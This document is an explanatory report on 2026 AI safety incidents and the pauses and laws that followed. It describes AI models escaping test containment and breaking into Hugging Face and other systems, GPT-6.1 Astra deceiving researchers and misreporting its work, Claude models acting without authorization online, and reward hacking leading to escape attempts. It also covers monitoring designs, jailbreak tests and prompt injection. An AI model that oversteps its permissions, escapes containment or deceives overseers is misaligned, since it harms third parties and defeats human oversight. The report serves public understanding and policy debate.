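The victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI (2026) explained that its staff had been running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software, on GPT-5.6 Sol and the more capable prototype. They had switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking to measure the models' full hacking ability. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models got out, inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to get them.

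This was an unauthorized action, like the deletion of Summer Yue's emails but far more serious. OpenAI's evidence suggested that the models were only trying to solve the test. They also used exposed login details to get into four accounts at four other services. Security staff at both companies noticed the activity, and Hugging Face stopped it on its own systems.

OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype. It asked CrowdStrike, a security company, to check its understanding of the incident, and asked two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models had behaved.

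OpenAI later tested the safeguards on its commercial products and concluded that they would have prevented the break-in. This is reassuring for customers, but it doesn't make testing safe, because a developer has to turn those safeguards off to find out what a model can do. The only protections left during such a test are the containment around the model and the model's own tendency to stay inside it, and both failed in this case.

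### Astra and the Critical threshold

On August 7, OpenAI announced that another model might be more dangerous. Its latest tests of Astra, which it was still developing, meant that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the definition from the company's Preparedness Framework. A model is Critical if it can do either of these things:

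- find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and write working exploits for them, at every level of severity and without human help;
- devise a new kind of attack on a well-protected target and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI had rated none of its earlier models above High. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was rated High, was involved in the Hugging Face incident, but Astra was not. A model rated Critical that misbehaved in a test could presumably do more damage.

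OpenAI acted on a suspicion that Astra warranted a Critical rating. It reached this conclusion on the evening of August 6, published it the next day, and confirmed the rating only on September 1. If it had waited for confirmation, its staff might have worked with Astra for more than three weeks under weaker security rules. Acting early had a smaller downside, since OpenAI could have lifted the extra precautions if the model had turned out to be less capable.

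### What OpenAI paused

Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for succeeding. A model at this stage often runs code and uses other tools, so it can cause harm before anyone decides whether to release it.

| What OpenAI stopped | For how long |
|---|---|
| Research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access | From just after the incident. A more limited and secure form of code execution returned "fairly quickly", and staff reviewed the rest case by case |
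| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, including some of Astra's training | Two weeks |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 |
| Internal work with Astra that fell short of the new security rules | From August 7 until each project met the rules |

On August 18, a significant number of the Astra projects were still waiting. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, so the pause most affected other research. Some smaller experimental training runs were still on hold on September 1.

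Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this was the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model's development specifically because of its hacking ability. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview for that reason in April, but it had already built that model, whereas OpenAI interrupted Astra's development. But OpenAI's longest training pause seems to have affected later versions of Astra, so it probably did little to delay the first one.

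OpenAI used the time to separate its research systems more strictly from the internet and from one another, so that a model that breaks through one barrier should still face another. It also extended its monitoring, which before the incident had concentrated on the work the company considered riskiest and had left some training and testing with tools unmonitored.

The new monitoring works in stages, much as Fable 5's safeguards do. Small detectors run at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. If the investigators find a likely breach of an important security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

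OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, though this varies a lot between kinds of work. At that rate, a company with a fixed supply of computing power would have to run about a sixth less of the activity. The August changes therefore continued to use computing power after the pauses ended.

### The evidence for releasing Astra

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, confirmed that Astra was Critical. The model had scored 100% on a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that its training data might have included some of the answers, so it built another version of the test from 20 recently disclosed vulnerabilities. Astra did much better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate assessments, experts found that Astra could defeat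 the protections of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

In the same post, OpenAI said that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which is the framework's condition for release. OpenAI's main evidence was a comparison with its previous model.

| OpenAI's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful requests in cyber jailbreak tests | 59% | 91.5% |
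| Tried to attack surrounding systems in tests built on the Hugging Face incident | 56% | None |

For the tests based on the incident, OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a tempting target in the security systems around them. A model could keep working on its task or cheat by attacking the target. Sol often attacked it, while Astra never did and still solved some of the tasks legitimately. In another test, an automatic reviewer had just refused to let the model run a command, and Astra never tried to get around the refusal.

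OpenAI designed these tests, ran them and decided that the results were good enough. Its system card for the model also covers alignment evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception. But the card is dated September 3, the day the release began, so the public could not examine it beforehand.

In the jailbreak test, the share of harmful requests that the model itself failed to refuse fell by a factor of almost five, from 41% to 8.5%. OpenAI also had classifiers behind the model to catch some of the rest. But Astra is much better at hacking than Sol. If a successful jailbreak of Astra does more than five times as much damage as one of Sol, the expected harm from each attempt has gone up despite the better refusals. OpenAI did not publish an estimate of that damage in its post, so readers cannot conclude from the percentages alone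 that the risk was low enough.

On September 1, OpenAI was also still looking for jailbreaks, running a new round of attacks on its safeguards with its latest automated attackers. Similarly, Anthropic launched Fable 5 while the UK institute was still making progress against it.

The zero in the other test is impressive, but OpenAI had built the test after studying the failure, and had paid special attention in training to whether Astra stayed within its permitted scope. The result is good evidence that the company corrected a fault it knew about, but weaker evidence about faults nobody has seen yet. The exact figures also seem sensitive to how OpenAI ran or scored the test. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time, not 56%.

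### What stayed restricted

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, first to a limited set of organizations and then, over the following days, to paying ChatGPT users and developers. It kept the most advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers. Other defenders would get them later through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. For accounts that OpenAI considered higher risk, the model refused a wider range of requests.

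A separate monitor watched for unauthorized actions by the model. If the monitor stopped a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user might have to review the action before the model continued. For customers who connected their own software to Astra, the task would end. OpenAI warned that the monitor would sometimes interrupt harmless work, including work unrelated to security.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* points out that the limits would also keep some businesses and public agencies from using the model to find their own weaknesses. OpenAI accepted this, and its researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that without proper safeguards, the same abilities could make attackers more effective.

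The restrictions are a reasonable form of staged release, but they depend on the safeguards OpenAI had just tested. Astra's published hacking scores came from the version with Daybreak Blue access, and the public version is apparently the same model with tighter controls. Someone who gets past those controls may therefore gain some of the abilities OpenAI reserved for defenders.

### The September pause

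An emergency soon tested OpenAI's improved monitoring. On September 20, twenty-three days after the largest training run restarted, an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment. It contacted an outside chatbot for help with a research question, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have shut down automatically, but it continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI's August procedure gave staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm or pause the activity, so either they missed that deadline or they did not consider the alert serious enough for the rule to apply.

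The harm was slight compared with the break-in at Hugging Face, but the escape casts serious doubt on the work that had ended the August pause. OpenAI had restarted its largest run because new security requirements were in place, and within a month a model had found a gap and the emergency stop had failed. Before resuming work, a developer that has built a new safeguard should check that the whole safeguard works, including that it actually stops the model.

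On Friday, September 25, OpenAI announced a second pause, covering training, evaluations and any use of its most capable models with tools. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) connected the pause with other incidents the company had disclosed a few hours earlier. Over the summer, OpenAI agents collecting information from federal websites had gone beyond their instructions. In one case they reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. The agents do not appear to have disclosed any nonpublic information. According to TechSpot, OpenAI's own incident report gave the September 20 escape as the reason for the pause.

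The evaluation group Transluce separately reported that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into an Education Department website. OpenAI did not confirm this, and the department found no evidence that its website or databases were affected.

In June, the US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 over a jailbreak that had done no known damage. After OpenAI's agents overstepped on government websites, the government left the decision to OpenAI. President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

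OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It would first validate its fixes and complete further adversarial testing, in which people or other models try to break the protections. It also abandoned the training run of the model that had escaped and planned to start again with better alignment training. This was a sensible precaution, because the model may have learned bad behavior that stronger containment would only hide.

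These conditions were better than a fixed number of weeks because they were tied to the fault that had caused the pause. But OpenAI still decided for itself whether it was confident enough. At least some of the paused work must have resumed by mid-November, since the company tested and released a new model then. OpenAI expected to "hit pause" again as other problems emerged.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, the model OpenAI did not release

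Within days of the September pause, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarizes the report. OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. In internal tests, however, it disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks.

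Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorized scope and whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). OpenAI concluded that the model did not quite meet the company's standard for release.

These two faults are worse together. Suppose an agent exceeds its permissions in 2% of tasks and fails to report a quarter of those cases. In 1,000 tasks, it leaves five problems that the user does not know about. If both rates double, the number rises to 20. A user can often undo an action that the agent admits to, such as moving a file without permission, but a false report removes that chance. The danger is greater in longer tasks, because a person who hands over a day's work relies on the agent's summary of it.

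OpenAI's comparison also suggests a rule of withholding a new model if it behaves worse than the one it replaces. Testers can apply this rule without agreeing on an acceptable level of risk. But if the old model was already too dangerous, a new one can pass while being just as dangerous. Test scores also vary by chance, so a new model that is exactly as safe as the old one will do slightly worse on about half of any large set of tests. Someone still has to decide how large a decline matters, and on which tests.

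OpenAI gave up less with this decision than it would have by withholding its first Astra, because customers could go on using GPT-6 Astra and a replacement was only weeks away. The decision still took restraint, since it meant forgoing an upgrade OpenAI had expected to be a major improvement. It also showed that a company can act when a model behaves worse in tests, before a customer gets hurt.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, seven weeks after news of the cancellation. Its reasons for cancelling the earlier model are clearer than what it did in between to correct the faults. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the new model did better than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated the new model's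 risk as Critical for cybersecurity, and High for biology and chemistry and for AI self-improvement. Customers can't tell from these measures of capability whether the model stays within its permissions or reports its actions honestly.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception". The title suggests that it covers tests of whether a model is honest when something prevents it from finishing a task, which is close to GPT-6.1's problem with reporting its actions. The most useful evidence would be a comparison of GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the two evaluations that Jain named, with an explanation of what changed in training. Outsiders could then tell whether the fault had been corrected or the standard had changed.

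### Anthropic's pauses after its own incidents

OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to look for similar incidents in its own tests. On July 30 it reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Less than a week later, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. In all these tests the models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking.

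Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a post dated August 31, explains what went wrong and what the company paused. In the three July cases, an outside company's test environment had internet access by mistake, although the instructions told Claude that it had no access and that its surroundings were simulated. When Claude saw evidence that the systems were real, it may have explained it away. In one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real website.

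Anthropic accepted that the faulty setup contributed, but it also blamed Claude's willingness to take harmful actions on the real internet to complete a narrow task. As at OpenAI, better containment would have prevented the harm without correcting that willingness.

Anthropic paused three kinds of work:

- **Outside hacking tests of unreleased models.** It resumed these once the testers had agreed to a set of safety practices.
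- **Its own hacking tests of unreleased models.** It stopped these briefly while it installed new monitoring and stronger isolation.
- **Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models.** It stopped this for several weeks. By August 31 most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review or an updated classifier.

The new classifier looks for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Before each evaluation, outside testers now have to check that the environment is closed and that the model can solve the task, since an agent facing an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around it. They also have to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still applies if someone has left a connection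 open. The statement "You do not have internet access" would then be false, and may persuade the model that nothing it sees is real.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic restarted work after adding protections but before it fully understood the models' behaviour. It was still analysing the incidents and was planning an independent review with METR. The pause gave it time for engineering work that it could finish in weeks. Waiting for a complete explanation of why models do such things would have required a much longer pause.

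### An earlier freeze and an experiment on cheating

The August post also disclosed a pause that predated all of these incidents. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than its staff could check them. Some contained loopholes that let a model earn a reward without doing the work, known as reward hacking. In April the company froze all changes to the tasks in its main reinforcement learning system for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks as faulty and reinstated each one only after someone had fixed it.

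To test whether faulty tasks could cause the kind of behaviour seen in the summer, Anthropic then trained a model on 80 real tasks in which cheating was possible. In simulations based partly on the UK and Hugging Face incidents, the model tried to break out of its environment and attack other systems. It also tampered with its own rewards and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building biological weapons. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less.

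The experiment gives developers a reason to stop training and fix faulty tasks. A model that learns to cheat on training tasks can carry the habit into dangerous situations, and a safeguard added later, at release, may only hide it. The result doesn't show that faulty tasks caused the July incidents, since Anthropic chose unusually bad ones for the experiment. A month-long freeze did not prevent those incidents. The company suspects that its work in the spring prevented worse ones, which is plausible but hard to test.

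Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet what Anthropic called strict exit criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. These criteria were internal, but they are a useful model for a pause because Anthropic set them separately for each team, so one unfinished repair did not have to hold up the other teams.

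Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary changes of pace were "a good first step". But he wanted predictable pacing that outsiders could verify, and he thought serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. OpenAI's failed shutdown on September 20 supported his concern about the controls.

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* notes that neither company was stopping all development. Anthropic had argued that there was no immediate need to pause as long as its safety measures were followed. The incidents showed gaps in those measures, especially in tests run by other organizations, but did not disprove Anthropic's argument.

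### Three separate delays in Amodei's November essay

In his November 30 essay, Amodei described three further delays at Anthropic. Unlike the summer pauses, the best known of these delays did not follow an incident. The three affected different stages of development and had different conditions for ending, although CyberScoop's headline and opening presented them as a single six-week delay to one model's release.

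| What Anthropic delayed | For how long | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Better protection against theft of the model, and better alignment |
| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | Stronger protection against harmful use by customers |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | While staff continued testing and strengthened monitoring | Safer use inside the company |

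Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large collection of text and other data. Delaying it affects a model that does not exist yet, so customers may not notice for months. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic's current models stayed available. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to alignment and related projects.

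Amodei described the pretraining delay as a precaution. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that he wanted to hold the company "to a higher standard of safety". He could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. The date gives staff something to plan around, but Anthropic itself judges whether progress is sufficient.

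The release pause comes closest to withholding a capability until a known vulnerability is under control. Anthropic postponed some launches because it had found that its classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", and it made removing or at least reducing this weakness the condition for release. The announcement sets no numerical threshold, such as how many jailbreak attempts the improved classifiers must withstand.

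The Hugging Face incident had exposed a gap in release pauses, which do not restrict a company's own staff. Anthropic addressed this gap by also limiting internal use, which reduced the number of places where an unreleased model could act without permission.

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei presents this as a first step towards preventing AI systems from improving their successors without human guidance. The delay gives staff time to find a dangerous fault before the model can influence the next one, though some faults take longer than two weeks to appear.

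### Was the delay costly, and was it real?

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months, the delay would use up half of that lead. The announcement also came eleven days after Anthropic's stock market debut, when investors had new reason to care about its speed. But OpenAI had also interrupted its training that autumn, which made Anthropic less likely to fall behind.

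*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) drew mixed reactions on the forum LessWrong. One commenter, RogerDearnaley, praised the costly changes that came with the delay and defended Anthropic's refusal to stop altogether while others continued. If advanced AI has an 80% chance of turning out well when Anthropic develops it quickly, but only a 60% chance when a rival does, then stopping alone would lower the chance of a good outcome by giving the rival the lead.

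The argument depends on Anthropic being safer than its competitors, which its own staff are poorly placed to judge. It is also much weaker against a short delay than against a permanent stop. Suppose the same figures hold and a six-week delay gives Anthropic a 10% chance of losing the lead. The delay is still worthwhile if it raises the chance that Anthropic's model turns out well from 80% to a little over 82%. Nobody can estimate these chances so precisely, but a small safety improvement can justify a modest risk of losing the lead.

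Another commenter, Archimedes, asked how anyone could tell whether the announcement was "safety-washing". If Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and already planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training, the delay would barely slow it down. A third commenter, Jacob Young, replied that if the company secretly carried on after such a public statement, an employee would probably expose it.

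A whistleblower might reveal a false claim that training had stopped. It would be harder to show that Anthropic had never intended to start in November, because the evidence would be in its internal plans. Outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now work inside the company and have "employee-like access" to its models. If that access extends to training schedules and Anthropic lets them publish what they find, they could check when the run was originally due to start and when it does start.

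## Legal powers to stop or recall an AI release

OpenAI and Anthropic could end their autumn pauses whenever they chose, because no law had required them to pause. Developers in the United States don't need government permission to release a model. US and EU officials have some power to stop or reverse a release, but the laws they would use differ widely in what they cover and what evidence they require.

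| Law | Who can act | What they can do | What they must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export-control law | Commerce Department | Require a licence before foreign nationals use a model | That national security or foreign policy calls for it |
| US executive order of June 2, 2026 | Nobody, without the developer's consent | Test a model for up to 30 days before its first outside release | Nothing, since the tests are voluntary |
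| California's SB 53 | State attorney general | Seek penalties, but not block a release | Missing or false disclosures, or a broken safety framework |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model in the EU | That the step is "necessary and appropriate" |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, mostly from December 2027 | National authorities | Order a repair, withdrawal or recall | A breach of the security rules or a significant security risk |

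### The June executive order

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) ten days before the government forced Fable 5 off the market. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

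The order's binding instructions all go to federal agencies, not companies. It sets no penalty for a developer that refuses to take part or that releases a model after officials find a serious flaw. It also rules out using its provisions on frontier models to create a mandatory licence or approval. PBS reported that Trump had declined to sign an earlier version in May because he did not want to endanger the US lead in AI, and that some in the industry had expected a longer review than 30 days.

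The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order "voluntary in form" but thought its tests and review window were a significant step towards government evaluation of models before release. That seems right, because a company may find it hard to refuse officials who have other powers. The order's ban on licensing applies only to its section on frontier models and does not change existing statutes, including the export-control law that Commerce used against Anthropic.

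In September Trump and six AI companies signed a second voluntary arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, 2026).

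### Export controls as a recall power

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends a technology abroad or shares it with a foreign national in the United States. Its regulations let it impose this requirement on a single company by letter, without first publishing a rule. Congress also exempted these decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies usually use to challenge an agency's reasoning in court. Commerce can therefore act within hours and does not have to publish its evidence.

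The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the June directive as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Officials probably chose export controls because they were the fastest legal option available. They are poorly suited to jailbreaks because they distinguish between users by nationality, while a jailbreak works for anyone who knows it.

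If Anthropic had been able to check its users' nationality, it could have kept selling Fable 5 to Americans, and an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider controls on which nationalities can reach a model through their systems. As more companies follow that advice, export controls will become less effective as a way to recall a model.

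The directive shut out foreign employees, some of whom may have been needed to repair the safeguards. Export law also has no standard for how well a model must resist jailbreaks.

It is also legally unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, because the customer receives answers while the model stays on the company's servers. Commerce has in the past advised cloud providers that letting someone run software online does not by itself export the software. The government could reply that the answers contain controlled technical information, but this would be easier to argue for a working exploit than for a meeting summary.

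### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill for a more direct power on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would make large developers keep the technical ability to shut their systems down. The secretary of homeland security could order a company to use it, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, if a "covered incident" had occurred. An AI system would cause such an incident if it did any of these things:

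- sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- behaved in a way its developer or operator did not intend and caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

The order would have to be proportionate. A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and petition a federal appeals court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Defying the order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

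This procedure is fairer than the one Anthropic went through in June, because the company would know what had triggered the order and could appeal. But the bill would have been little use in either of the summer's main cases. Amazon's researchers had demonstrated a jailbreak, and nobody had been hurt. The Hugging Face break-in began in a test and involved an unreleased model, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to third parties.

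The bill may leave another gap because it covers a company only if the technology earned at least $500 million in the previous calendar year. If "technology" means a particular model, a new model would be exempt in its first year, when its flaws are least understood. Fable 5, for example, earned nothing in 2025. The secretary could fix this by rule, since the bill lets the department update its definitions.

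The fourth kind of incident, by contrast, is very broad. An email agent that obeys hidden text in an advertisement is pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. Read literally, the bill would require a covered company to report every such hijacking to the department within 15 days, though the sponsors probably had more serious incidents in mind.

At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-ranking post, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. Senator John Kennedy had prepared a kill switch bill in September. At that time Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on it or on two other AI bills. Senator Rand Paul then blocked Kennedy's attempt to pass his bill quickly, according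 to Mark (2026) in *AI kill switch bill is dead*.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes the largest developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. By the time they deploy a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarizes their risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation.

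This law lets California penalize a developer that breaks its own published framework, but not block a release. If a company's framework says it will withhold a model until certain safeguards are ready, that promise becomes enforceable, which gives companies a reason to promise less. Companies can also change a framework as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days, so Anthropic was free in February to drop its unconditional commitment to pause.

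New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition, the closest either state came to a legal duty to withhold a model.

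Congress may yet override the states. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published a summary of a revised version that would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one, but she had not yet released the text (Broadband Breakfast).

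### The EU's power to recall a model

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission an explicit recall power. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, which covers the leading models. Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must test it, including with adversarial attacks, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and other security threats. The developer does not need the Commission's approval before releasing the model.

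The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents and test a model itself. Under Article 93 it can then request that the developer reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The evidence the Commission needs depends on the remedy. It can ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk only if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". For a recall, Article 93 requires only that the step be "necessary and appropriate". This test is oddly vague for the harsher remedy, though the Commission must also act proportionately and a developer can challenge its decision in court. The Commission may first hold talks with the developer and make the developer's promises binding. Commerce made a similar deal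 with Anthropic in June, but without a published procedure.

In July 2026, an amendment to the Act known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission's powers over general-purpose models still began in August 2026, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report on Lieu's website.

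Many leading developers have also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models. Signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. The code lists cyberattacks among those risks, so a serious jailbreak of a model like Fable 5 could count against release. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk.

The Commission can act only on incidents it knows about, and the duty to report them is less clear than it should be. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the legal research institute LawAI, argues that the duty depends heavily on one definition and may miss important cases. Under the Act, a "serious incident" must lead to harm such as a death, serious damage to property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A model that breaks out of a test but does little damage might not qualify,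 even though regulators need that kind of warning. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and has not said whether it told the EU about a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

### Would prompt injection breach the Cyber Resilience Act?

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models mainly concern large-scale dangers. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is more relevant to an agent that a stranger can hijack by email. It covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network, and bars manufacturers from selling them with "known exploitable vulnerabilities". The ban applies from December 11, 2027. Products put on the market before then are exempt unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them.

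Since September 11, 2026, the Act has required manufacturers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that an attacker is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and to follow up with a fuller notification within 72 hours. A criminal's successful injection could trigger this duty well before the sales rule takes effect.

A browser such as ChatGPT Atlas is clearly a product under the Act. The Act also covers processing on the manufacturer's servers if the product needs it to perform one of its functions, so OpenAI could not avoid the Act by arguing that the model runs on its servers and not on the user's device. A chatbot that people use only through a website is more likely to fall outside the Act.

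Prompt injection also seems to fit the definitions. A vulnerability is a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, and it is exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively under practical conditions. It therefore matters little whether prompt injection is called a defect or, as the security blog mbgsec calls it, a design choice. Developers have known about prompt injection since 2022, and attackers have used it outside the laboratory.

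The harder problem is that the wording doesn't settle what counts as one vulnerability. If it means the general susceptibility of language models to hostile text, almost no agent that reads email or web pages could legally be sold. If it means a particular attack that works on a particular product, a developer could comply by blocking every known attack before each release.

The narrower reading is more likely to prevail, because the Act ties its security requirements to a risk assessment and requires security appropriate to the risks. A developer could argue that it had reduced the risk from injection to an acceptable level by limiting what the agent can do. That argument would be fairly strong for an agent that cannot send data out or spend money without approval, but much weaker for one that has access to a user's bank account and is protected only by the model's training and a classifier.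 Authorities could order the second kind off the market, and fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### Proposals for a power to pause

Amodei wants Congress to create a stronger power over AI releases than any US official now has. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) compares frontier models to aircraft, which need a regulator's approval before they carry passengers. It proposes mandatory outside testing of large models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the tests revealed unacceptable risks.

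A confidential Anthropic draft, which Politico obtained in October, was more specific about what counts as unacceptable. It would let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). California uses nearly the same figures to define catastrophic risk.

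Harm from prompt injection would rarely reach that $1 billion threshold. At the rate estimated earlier, an agent with a million users would have about 1,500 successful hijackings a year, so each would have to cost about $670,000. A power like this could justify withholding a model like Mythos, but withholding an ordinary email agent would require a different law.

In his November essay, Amodei set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing the frontier. The commentator Michael Parekh explains in *AI: Pacing 2.0* (2026) that the government could block a training run as well as a release. Parekh calls the combination close to "a license to train". It would also cover unreleased models, such as the prototype in the Hugging Face break-in.

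Amodei considered two ways to slow development. The government could limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, or it could block models whose capabilities become dangerous before their safeguards are adequate. He prefers the second because it rewards companies for making their models safer. A limit on computing power would slow careful and careless developers alike. A block would also end once a company's safeguards were good enough. CyberScoop reports that he suggested letting a federal body decide when a pause is warranted. He called it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which, judging by its name, may be a successor to CAISI.

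LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* argues that if the United States paused alone, Chinese models would catch up and pose the danger instead. Like the argument about rival companies, this objection is stronger against a long halt than against delaying one model by a few weeks.

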